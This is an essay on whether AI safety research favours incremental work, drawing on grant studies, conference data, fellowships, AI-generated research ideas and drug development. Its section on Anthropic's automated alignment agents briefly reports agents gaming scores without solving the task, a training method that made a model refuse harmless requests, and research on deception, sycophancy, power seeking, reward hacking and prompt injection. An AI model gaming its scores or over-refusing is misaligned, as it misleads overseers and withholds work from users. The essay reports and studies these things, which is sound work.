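Funders can also give researchers more time before asking for results. In US biomedicine, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funds defined projects with fairly short review cycles. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people for longer, gives them more freedom and tolerates early failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had similar records.

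The HHMI investigators produced 39% more papers than a comparison group of early-career prize winners, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also moved into newer topics and had more flops. More hits and more flops would be expected if the funding encouraged risk, whereas simply choosing better scientists should have reduced the number of flops.

HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, though. Its selectors may have recognised promise that publication records don't capture, and its generous funding makes it hard to separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effect of extra money. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and notes that HHMI funds a narrow elite. Azoulay himself has said it is unclear how well the model would scale.

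This is moderate evidence that established AI safety researchers would take more risks with longer grants, but much weaker evidence about someone three months into their first project, who may need frequent feedback more than freedom.

### Machine learning conferences

Reviews at machine learning conferences are noisy. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 23% of them. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Such noise can favour small projects, though it doesn't show that reviewers are biased against novelty. If each paper has a one in four chance of acceptance, a researcher who writes four variants has a 68% chance of getting at least one accepted, compared with 25% for someone who spends the same time on one bold paper.

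Reviewers' use of chatbots could weaken any preference for new ideas. Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand their reviewing to ChatGPT, and that ICML, another leading conference, has condemned the practice. Language models tend to give middling novelty scores, so a reviewer who copied those scores would rarely reject a variant of existing work for lack of originality or reward an original paper.

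Many AI safety researchers avoid academic conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Other researchers told David Krueger, an AI professor, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

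Publishing without peer review could make research more or less novel. Someone with a strange idea can post it on LessWrong the same day and get detailed comments. But no one outside the community has to review it first, so the author may not learn that another field already had the idea. The Alignment Forum is more selective. New members have to earn the trust of existing ones, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. It is unclear whether these practices make the field more or less original overall.

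### Research inside companies

AI companies attract safety researchers with computing power, access to models and high pay. The average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. Researchers inside a company may also discover things that nobody outside could. But access varies, and some employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics do.

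Among the conditions people blame for incremental work in AI safety, researchers' move to companies has the most direct evidence. In the study of 143,000 AI researchers described earlier, those who moved from universities to companies went on to publish less novel work. However, the study covered AI in general, and only published work.

A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that most feedback from outside the research team was about appearances rather than quality. According to the employee, researchers who expected a paper to be refused asked themselves why they should "pour all this time into it". Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

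These are two anonymous accounts of one company, and they describe screening research for its potential to embarrass the company, not for its novelty. A routine test that exposes a flaw in a product might be harder to get approved than a very original paper that makes the company look good. This screening would still narrow the range of published work, and it would do so before there were any papers for reviewers or people surveying the field to count.

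### Dependence on a few funders

Outside the companies, AI safety depends heavily on one donor. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table shows estimates from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 guide, for the larger funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
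|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | not given | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | not given | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | none | $250 million |
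| Lightcone Commons | none | none | $20 million |

Coefficient gave 74% of the 2025 total. The effective number of funders, calculated with the formula used earlier for research agendas (1/Σs²), is about 1.8 in 2025 and 2.6 in 2026. These numbers are rough because many of the entries are guesses, some money appears under two funders, and the totals include policy work and training as well as research.

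Even the 2026 figure may overstate how independent the funders are, because several of them often support the same organisation. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main backers of one research nonprofit. Much of the money could also disappear at once if AI companies lost value. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) that the fortunes of Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, depend heavily on the value of these companies.

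These shares alone do not show that the funders make research less novel. One large funder can back a wider range of ideas than eight small funders that copy each other. Dan Hendrycks has attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", but the surge could instead have happened because many young researchers found the subject fascinating.

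Critics have also accused Coefficient of avoiding people who might say something weird or controversial, though they mostly had policy and reputation in mind. One reply was that Coefficient had only two people making technical safety grants at the time and wasn't funding much technical research. A good test would compare the research proposals Coefficient accepted with those it rejected, as Teplitskiy and colleagues did for journals, but this would miss ideas that nobody submitted. Those ideas may matter more than the rejected applications, because Coefficient usually finds its grantees through its own research.

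The size of a funder's grants may also affect what it can support. Coefficient's average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, and Manifund's was about $26,000. Manifund lets individual "regrantors" decide what to fund, sometimes within days. Small, quick grants suit someone who wants a few months to try an odd idea, but a project that needs several staff and a lot of computing has far fewer funders to apply to.

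### Short fellowships with a mentor

Many people now enter AI safety through fellowships, spending a few months on a project under an experienced researcher. The best known is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

Fellows in a training programme could easily reproduce their mentors' interests. A former participant recalled that between a third and a half of the projects in one earlier MATS cohort were in mechanistic interpretability. MATS later moved away from this concentration, so a programme can correct an imbalance as well as create one. The recollection also covers only the topics of the projects, and a fellow can do original work on a crowded topic.

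People who know the programme disagree about whether it needs more original fellows. One argued that most senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field mainly needs skilled people to run experiments. Another replied that the field lacks ideas likely to solve alignment. Both could be right if the senior researchers' untested ideas are mostly improvements to existing methods.

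Selection may matter as much as mentoring. With so many applicants, a programme is likely to rely on things it can score quickly, such as coding tests and earlier papers. MATS chose its early fellows more for their interest in a then-obscure field. One commenter suspected that these fellows were slightly weaker on average but included more of the very best people, though the commenter called this mostly armchair reasoning. If the suspicion is right, raising the average standard could make the field less original.

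The length of the fellowships is another reason for suspicion, because a fellow who needs a result within a few months to show a future employer has an incentive to choose a project that will almost certainly produce one. The HHMI results make this plausible, but HHMI investigators already had laboratories and reputations. A fellowship could test the idea fairly cheaply by offering a random half of its fellows a year's funding at the start, then later asking experts to compare the two groups' work without knowing which was which.

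### Attempts to widen the field

The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, one of the largest efforts to bring new people into the field. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the project has £27 million for some 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. Recipients can also get computing power, as well as advice from the institute's scientists. The project's advisers include the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

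OpenAI contributed $7.5 million and said it wanted to support independent research and "conceptual approaches" outside the leading companies. Such work probably suffers most when reviewers want early results. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are all backers, so some of the money comes from the companies whose influence it might balance. The number of projects doesn't show how many are new, because a group of cryptographers with an unfamiliar method would count the same as a group making another variant of preference training.

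Coefficient has used open calls to attract proposals, including one in early 2025 that offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. A list like this can draw people into neglected topics, but applicants can also see from it what the funder already has in mind. The medical school that Boudreau and colleagues studied, by contrast, named only a group of diseases and let applicants decide how to study them. Some of Coefficient's 226 grants in 2025 went to work it found in other ways, so the total doesn't measure how much the calls broadened the field.

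Some new money goes to familiar kinds of work. AI developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects the fund chose from more than 100 proposals. Some test whether AI agents could help with cyberattacks or cause large-scale harm. These tests may be very useful, but evaluations were already one of the field's busier areas. The list also includes a study of how sanctions emerge among interacting language models, a much less common topic.

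AE Studio looks for what it calls "neglected approaches" and carries out some of them. In one, "self-other overlap", researchers fine-tune a model so that its internal activity is similar when it reasons about itself and about others. The idea comes from research on empathy. Fine-tuning is an ordinary technique, but the proposed mechanism is unusual for AI safety. The model gave fewer deceptive answers in simple test scenarios. An approach may be neglected because experts saw that it wouldn't work, so a company that seeks out such approaches should expect most of them to fail.

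Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026, changes how funders make decisions. Its creators also run LessWrong, and their earlier software helped distribute more than $100 million. The platform pays evaluators 2% of the money that funders allocate on their advice. Evaluators can recommend any organisation, even one that hasn't applied, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow. Oliver Habryka writes in the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, that the platform places no vetoes or constraints on recommendations.

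Lightcone Commons could help ideas that divide opinion. Suppose four evaluators give a bold project 10, 9, 3 and 2, and give a safe one 7 each. A committee that ranks projects by average score will fund the safe one, which averages 7 to the bold one's 6. On Lightcone Commons, a funder who trusts either of the first two evaluators can fund the bold one. However, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers did not disagree more about novel manuscripts than about less novel ones. If the same is true of AI safety proposals, letting one enthusiast decide will help controversial projects more than novel ones.

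Lightcone Commons has chosen the grants for its first round, in which it expected to distribute about $20 million. Habryka wrote in the launch post that he hoped for further rounds every three months. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the first to provide money, so the platform has added new evaluators more than new sources of money so far. That may change which projects get funded if the evaluators disagree with the people who already advise those two donors.

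## AI systems as generators of research ideas

AI systems now propose research projects and carry some of them out, so the variety of future work in AI safety will depend partly on the variety of their ideas. Models could increase that variety, since they can draw on far more literature than any person can read and can try ideas that would take a human researcher months. They could also reduce it, because researchers in different places consult the same few models. In experiments so far, a single idea from a model has often looked as original as an expert's, but large sets of ideas from one model have been repetitive.

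### Early comparisons with human experts

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reported the first large comparison of research ideas from people and AI, before models could do much research on their own. Forty-nine language-model researchers each wrote one idea for a prompting project on a topic such as safety, factuality or coding, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model then put all the ideas into the same style, and 79 experts scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or the agent had written them. The agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference.

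The experts probably didn't submit their best work. Most came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance.

The agent's ideas were much less impressive as a group because most were duplicates. It produced 4,000 short ideas on each topic before choosing the best ones. It was given the titles of its earlier ideas and told to avoid repetition, yet only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct.

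In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one of the ideas to carry out. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. The table shows the ideas' average scores before and after execution.

| Measure (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
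|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also finished below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects, none of those final differences was statistically significant. The study is good evidence that experts had overrated the model's ideas on paper, and weaker evidence that the ideas were worse than human ones. In the 2024 study, reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and barely with feasibility (0.10), so practical difficulties had little effect on the scores until someone carried out the ideas.

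Some of the ideas that seemed novel also came from earlier work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that model-written research was plagiarised and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents, most of them generated with the code from the 2024 study. They judged that 24% had copied or borrowed heavily from earlier papers, and the original authors confirmed this. The figure rises to 36% if it includes cases in which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the original authors. The agent's own check for copying had rejected only about 1% of its proposals.

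Gupta and Pruthi had no human-written proposals for comparison, and experts looking for overlap would surely find some in those too. But their result shows that an idea can get a high novelty score simply because the reviewer doesn't know the paper it came from. Casper made much the same complaint about human researchers who renamed "entanglement".

### The range of ideas from newer models

More recent models still seem to favour a few kinds of idea. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works it probably built on. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, also one of the nine, then sorted the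 human and model ideas by the gap they addressed and the method they used, with seven categories for each.

12% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47–64% of each model's ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human ideas and 23–39% of the models' ideas.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan summarise the spread with normalised entropy, which is 1 if all seven categories are equally common and 0 if every idea falls into one. For the kind of gap, the human papers scored 0.926 and the models between 0.550 and 0.758. Raising 7 to the power of each score gives an equivalent number of equally common categories, 6.1 for the human papers and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models. This formula differs from the 1/Σs² used earlier for research agendas. Larger models were not reliably more varied, and OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open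 model scored lower than its 20-billion-parameter one.

The experiment probably exaggerates the difference. A model given a handful of abstracts and asked for gaps across them will naturally produce ideas that connect those abstracts, while the human researchers could draw on everything else they knew. The experiment also compares one model with thousands of research teams, any one of which might have a favourite kind of project too. The results are best read as showing what could happen if thousands of teams took their ideas from the same model.

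Someone reading the ideas one at a time might not notice the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas averaged 2.60 on a 0-to-3 scale of how precisely an idea identified an obstacle, and the human papers averaged 2.56.

### Automated alignment research at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further and let AI agents run alignment experiments themselves. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported on nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

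score = (strong model trained by the method − weak teacher)/(strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, a strong model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, and a strong model trained by the new method is right 75% of the time, the method closes three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

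That score overstates how useful the methods would be elsewhere. The agents could submit unlimited attempts, and some found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. When the researchers tested two of the agents' methods on new data, both worked on mathematics but one failed on coding. In a trial on a production Claude model, one method produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise.

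Wen and colleagues also tested whether parallel agents would settle on the same ideas. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon settled on a few families of methods, such as self-training. When each agent started with a different broad direction, their methods stayed varied and they improved faster. This resembles Kitcher's conclusion about laboratory heads who can move several people at once.

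*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each fault. They proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the score and tried again. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. The researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed on each benchmark, and the score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%, so agents had good reason not to neglect any benchmark. The researchers disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

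The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. These methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models. They beat the best of 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers tackled. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts at each fault, so the comparison is weak evidence of whose first ideas were better.

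The agents' methods were very similar. On sycophancy, 98% used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. Anthropic says in its summary that the agents mostly converged on methods favoured in the literature and improved them over many iterations. Critics accuse human safety researchers of doing nearly the same thing.

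Giving the agents different starting ideas did not help with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The researchers gave each of five agents in a team a different human idea and compared these mixed teams with teams that shared one idea. The mixed teams began with more variety, equivalent to about 3.7 equally common families of methods instead of 2.8, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. Later in the runs, all the teams had the equivalent of only about 1.3 families out of a possible eight, and the mixed teams scored no better.

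It is unclear why assigned directions worked in April but not in August. The August agents had explicit permission to abandon their starting idea if something else clearly worked better, and they could see a leaderboard of everyone's results. But the April agents also shared their findings, and the tasks and models differed.

The August results also give some support to the view that clustering can be sensible. Across the ten faults, agents that explored more widely did not get higher scores. On jailbreaks and on a fault in which models conceal their uncertainty, the agents switched from one common method to another when the second performed better, so they weren't just copying the most popular paper. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both worked by training the model to give the same honest answer whether or not a user pressures it.

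Agents can also produce less familiar methods when asked. In two further runs, a language model blocked any proposal it did not find surprising enough. The winning methods' surprise ratings rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, and their benchmark scores were as good or better. In a separate test using simulated conversations, the new power-seeking method was much safer than the old one, but the new sycophancy method was worse than the old one and barely improved on the untrained model. These were single runs, and language models are unreliable judges of novelty, but the results suggest that the agents' lack of variety is partly a default that instructions can change.

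### AI use and the range of topics in science

Studies of whole literatures have found that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. They turned each paper into an embedding and measured how much of the embedding space a sample of papers covered. Samples of papers using AI typically covered 4.63% less than samples of other papers. The researchers also found 22% less engagement between scientists.

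They describe this as AI shrinking the range of science, but the data show only an association. AI methods work best where there is plenty of data, so scientists who already study data-rich topics are more likely to adopt them. AI papers would then cluster even if nobody had changed topic. Shared terms such as "neural network" may also be enough to make papers' embeddings similar. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could cover a narrower range than other papers and still add to what science covers as a whole. Measuring the effect of AI would require following the same scientists before and after they adopted it, or giving the tools to a randomly chosen group.

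AI could plausibly cause narrowing, though. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Part of that gap must come from who chooses to use AI, but the advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. Ambitious researchers could reasonably decide to pick topics that suit the tools.

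*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) found a similar pattern in 227 million works from 1960 to 2024. The study used a language model to separate works that used AI as a research method from those that only discussed it. Works that used AI concentrated on fewer topics and relied more on established statistical methods. They were cited more, but in most fields they were also retracted more often.

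The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than their size suggests, because both used the OpenAlex database and neither could measure what the same researchers would have done without AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues also classified works by their abstracts, which often don't mention AI. In a check of about 348,000 articles, AI methods appeared in 7.6% of the full texts but only 2.1% of the abstracts. The comparison group therefore included many AI users, which probably made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

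Neither study provides much evidence about models that suggest research ideas. In most of the papers, researchers used AI to analyse data, often with methods much older than chatbots. Hao and colleagues call their analysis of language models preliminary.

AI tools could also affect variety by increasing the number of papers. If Chu and Evans are right that unfamiliar ideas are harder to notice when a field publishes too many papers, AI could slow a field down even if AI-generated ideas were as varied as people's.

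### Mathematics as a test of originality

Mathematics offers a stricter test than reviewers' first impressions, because mathematicians can check whether a result is correct. Si and colleagues (2025) note that AI agents have developed new, efficient algorithms for multiplying matrices and optimal constructions for open mathematical problems.

These are real discoveries, but a correct result doesn't show how new the ideas behind it were. A proof can combine familiar techniques, and a counterexample can be very inventive.

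Solving an open problem also means answering a question that people have already posed. Wentworth and other critics of AI safety mainly object to researchers' choice of problems, and a system that can solve any well-posed problem could still work only on the wrong ones.

### Whether this success carries over to safety

A computer can often check whether a proof is correct, but nobody can yet check whether a method will keep a far more capable AI system safe. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an online essay, argues that this difference matters less than it seems. Researchers can judge whether a safety paper is technically correct, whether others build on it and whether a tool works under stated assumptions about as well as in any other field. Only the question of whether the work will make superintelligent AI safe is unusually hard to judge. Medical researchers can't train an AI system on whether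 its ideas cure Alzheimer's disease either, because finding out would take too long. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to build systems with good research judgement in general, which would help safety too.

Anthropic's August results fit this argument fairly well, because many safety problems have benchmarks and the agents' gains extended to tests they hadn't seen. Agents may not need to solve the hardest problems directly. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Jan Leike hopes to build a model as good as people at alignment research, and one that people trust more than themselves to do it well. He considers this much easier than aligning a superhuman system.

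The same Anthropic report shows that results on one benchmark can mislead. In one test, Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored the agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−12%).

In another run, the agents tried to fix ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring method got 48 out of 100, but the researchers rejected it because the model had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best method that passed their checks got 22. The researchers noticed the extra refusals only because they had expected them and added a test beforehand, whereas a mathematician doesn't have to anticipate every way a proof could look correct but be wrong.

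Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automating such research can be dangerous because flawed human judgement lets an AI system's errors go unnoticed. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right". Si and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in their 2025 experiment, in which experts liked the model's ideas until other researchers tried them.

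The evidence suggests that AI will speed up safety research much more in areas that already have good tests than in areas that don't. The field's output, at least, would then become more concentrated in the areas with good tests. But AI could also free researchers for other work. Wen and colleagues argue that the time researchers spend on well-specified problems is taken from vaguer, riskier projects that need human judgement more. If employers and funders keep rewarding visible output, however, researchers may instead use AI to produce more variants of existing work.

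## Incremental and first-in-class drugs compared with AI safety research

Critics have complained for decades that drug companies make small variants of existing drugs. A first-in-class drug is the first approved drug to work by a given biological mechanism. Later drugs that use the same mechanism are called follow-on drugs, or "me-too" drugs by critics. Drug development is a useful comparison for AI safety because companies have to test their products on patients, and agencies in several countries then rate how much each new drug improves on existing treatment, which no agency does for variants of preference training.

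### How follow-on drugs arise

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease. The first company to pursue a target risks being wrong about its role in the disease, so a drug can act on the target as intended and still not help patients. According to *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, a 2026 essay, drugs most often fail when companies first test in patients whether acting on the target treats the disease, and only about 8% of drugs that enter clinical trials reach the market. Once one drug has worked, rivals know that the target is sound and can concentrate on finding a molecule that is more effective, has fewer side effects or is easier to take.

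Patents make incremental drugs worth developing. A patent on one molecule usually doesn't stop a rival from developing a different molecule for the same target. The rival gets its own patent, which generally lasts 20 years from filing, and can charge high prices until that patent expires. A company whose best-selling drug is about to lose its patent has a similar incentive to release a slightly different version.

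Approval rules also help incremental drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence that a drug is safe and effective, but not that it is better than the drugs on sale. Some countries pay less for drugs with no added benefit, though the penalty can be modest. In Germany, insurers negotiate a drug's price after an official assessment of its added benefit. *AMNOG Benefit Assessment in Germany*, which covers 2011 to 2023, found that the average discount from the launch price was 24% for drugs with an added benefit and 33% for drugs without one. Companies choose the launch price, so they can set it higher to allow for the discount.

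A follow-on drug that works no better than the original can still be useful if it brings prices down. California Healthline's *Prescription Drug ‘Follow-Ons’ Increase Competition, Reduce Prices, Tufts University Report Finds* describes a study in which cholesterol drug prices fell by 45% while companies introduced more than six such drugs. The centre that ran the study gets much of its money from drug companies.

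### Chemical similarity and the risk of novelty

Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured how new drug candidates were by comparing their chemical structures. They used the Tanimoto score, which divides the number of structural features two molecules share by the number found in either:

T = shared features/(features of A + features of B − shared features)

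If two molecules have 45 features each and share 40 of them, they have 50 different features between them and the score is 40/50, or 0.8. A score of 0 means they have no features in common. Krieger and colleagues compared each new candidate with every earlier one that had reached human trials and kept the highest score, so a low score means a novel drug. More than 15% of new candidates scored above 0.8.

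Unlike a citation count, this score is available before anyone knows whether the drug works. But similar molecules can have different effects, and dissimilar ones can have the same effect. The score also doesn't apply to biologics, drugs made from proteins, cells or tissues, which account for about a fifth of drug development. Still, drugs with novel structures often had novel targets too. A candidate one standard deviation more novel than another for the same disease was over 40% more likely to be the first for its broad class of target.

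Novel candidates failed more often. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty (0.21 on the similarity scale) lowered the chance of FDA approval by 4.4 percentage points, about a quarter of the 18% average. The difference disappeared among drugs that had reached phase 3, the large final trials, which suggests that companies discover most of the extra risk before they spend the most money.

Investors nevertheless seemed to value the novel candidates more. Krieger and colleagues looked at how a company's share price moved when it received a patent, and estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty raised the patent's value by about 10%. Share prices should already reflect the novel candidates' higher chance of failure. This evidence covers only 701 candidates from listed US companies, and it measures profit rather than health. However, the novel drugs that won approval were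 also more likely to get good ratings for clinical value.

If novel drugs are worth more, companies may develop so many similar ones because they have run out of good new ideas. Krieger and colleagues tested this by studying a windfall from 2003, when the US government extended Medicare, its public insurance for older people, to cover prescription drugs taken at home. Companies with long-lasting patents on drugs for the elderly could then expect much more money.

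Such companies might also have changed their research because the market for older people's drugs had grown. To separate the two effects, Krieger and colleagues compared companies that depended equally on older patients and had equally long patents overall, but differed in which drugs the patents protected. Suppose two companies each sell one drug mainly to older people and another mainly to younger people, and each is about to lose one patent. The company that keeps its patent on the drug for older people gets the bigger windfall, although both have the same reason to develop new drugs for older people.

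Companies that expected more money started more new projects. The increase came from relatively novel drugs, with no increase in candidates with similarity scores above 0.9. The companies also developed more drugs for children, which greater demand from the elderly can't explain. Krieger and colleagues conclude that companies avoid risky projects because a run of failures would force them to raise expensive outside money. The study tracks new drug candidates rather than patient outcomes, and most of its 270 companies were established, but it is good evidence that a shortage of ideas was not the only thing limiting the development of novel drugs.

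This gives some support to the idea that more secure funding would make AI safety research bolder, as the grant studies described earlier also suggest. It is less clear that funders need to discourage variants, because the companies added novel projects without dropping the similar ones.

### Races and imitations

A follow-on drug need not be a copy. *Competitiveness in Follow-on Drug R&D* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011) examined the development and patent histories of new drug classes over five decades. It found that many follow-on drugs were already in development before the first drug in their class reached the market, so their makers had been competing to be first rather than copying a successful drug. *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (DiMasi and Paquette, 2004) had reached the same conclusion. It also found that about a third of follow-on drugs had received a priority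 rating from the FDA, which suggests that regulators expected many of them to be more than duplicates.

The drug industry partly funded the 2011 study, and DiMasi had consulted for drug companies. But dates of patents and trials are hard to distort in a sponsor's favor. A race can also include some imitation, because a company can start after learning of a rival's promising early results but before the rival wins approval.

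Races between companies to develop similar drugs can be good for patients because nobody knows in advance which drug will fail. Troglitazone was the first of a new class of diabetes drugs called glitazones. It was withdrawn because it damaged some patients' livers, but pioglitazone, from the same class, remains in use. If every other company had avoided the target so as not to duplicate troglitazone, patients would have waited much longer for a safer version.

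Some variants in AI safety also look like the result of races between research groups. Two groups published inoculation prompting, for example, and at least four new SAE designs came out in 2024. Most DPO variants are harder to defend as products of a race, because their inventors started from the published formula and changed it.

### Benefit to patients

First-in-class drugs are a large minority of new drugs. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) lists 20 of the 46 novel drugs that its main drug centre approved in 2025, or 43%, as first-in-class. BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) found about as many first-in-class approvals in 2025 as in 2024.

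Drugs with a new mechanism are more likely to bring a large benefit, but most do not. Lexchin (2016), in *How Safe and Innovative Are First-in-Class Drugs Approved by Health Canada?*, studied 292 drugs that Canada approved between 1997 and 2012. He counted a drug as innovative if either a Canadian expert panel or Prescrire, an independent French drug journal, judged it a major therapeutic advance. Of the 98 first-in-class drugs, 16 (16%) met this standard, compared with 9 of the 194 others (about 5%).

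If two projects are otherwise similar, including in cost and chance of approval, the first-in-class one is therefore the better choice. But five in six first-in-class drugs were not innovative, and 9 of the 25 innovative drugs were follow-on drugs. Funding only new mechanisms would have missed more than a third of the major advances in this sample. Lexchin also found no statistically significant difference in how soon the two groups received serious safety warnings.

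Most new products add little, whatever their mechanism. Prescrire (2026) rated 119 new drugs and new uses of existing drugs in 2025. It judged 60 "nothing new" and put only three in its top two grades. Another 22 were "not acceptable", meaning they had no clear benefit and possible or real disadvantages. Over the ten years from 2016, 574 of its 1,094 ratings were "nothing new" and 14, about one in 80, were in the top two grades.

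German assessors have rated new drugs somewhat more favorably. They found no added benefit in 42% of assessments between 2011 and 2023, and a major added benefit in 2%. RAPS's *German study finds most new drugs fail to improve* reports a higher figure for 2011 to 2017, when one German agency found no evidence of added benefit in 125 of 216 assessments (58%). That count left out many drugs for rare diseases. A finding of no evidence can mean that the company ran the wrong trial, so these percentages are upper limits on the share of drugs that add nothing.

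Drugs that doctors use heavily can look much better. In *Therapeutic Benefit of Top-Selling Oncology Drugs in Medicare*, 39 of 48 rated cancer drugs had a high added benefit. If AI safety works the same way, the average variant could be nearly worthless while the few that companies adopt are very useful.

Expert ratings are an imperfect standard, though. *Added Therapeutic Benefits of Top‐Selling Drugs in Japan* compared ratings from Canada, France and Germany. All three countries had rated 14 of the drugs, and they disagreed about whether the added benefit was high or low for 11 of them. The raters disagreed this often even though they had clinical trials to go on, so experts would probably disagree even more about the value of an AI safety paper.

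### Statins and Nexium

Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that the liver uses to make it. Lovastatin became the first approved statin in the United States in September 1987. It was new in both mechanism and structure, and its highest similarity to any earlier candidate was 0.25. Pravastatin followed in October 1991 with a score of 0.61, and simvastatin two months later with 0.82. Lovastatin was the closest earlier molecule to both.

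Atorvastatin (Lipitor), which arrived in 1996, blocks the same enzyme as lovastatin but lowers cholesterol considerably more at the same dose. A company that refused to work on follow-on drugs would not have developed it.

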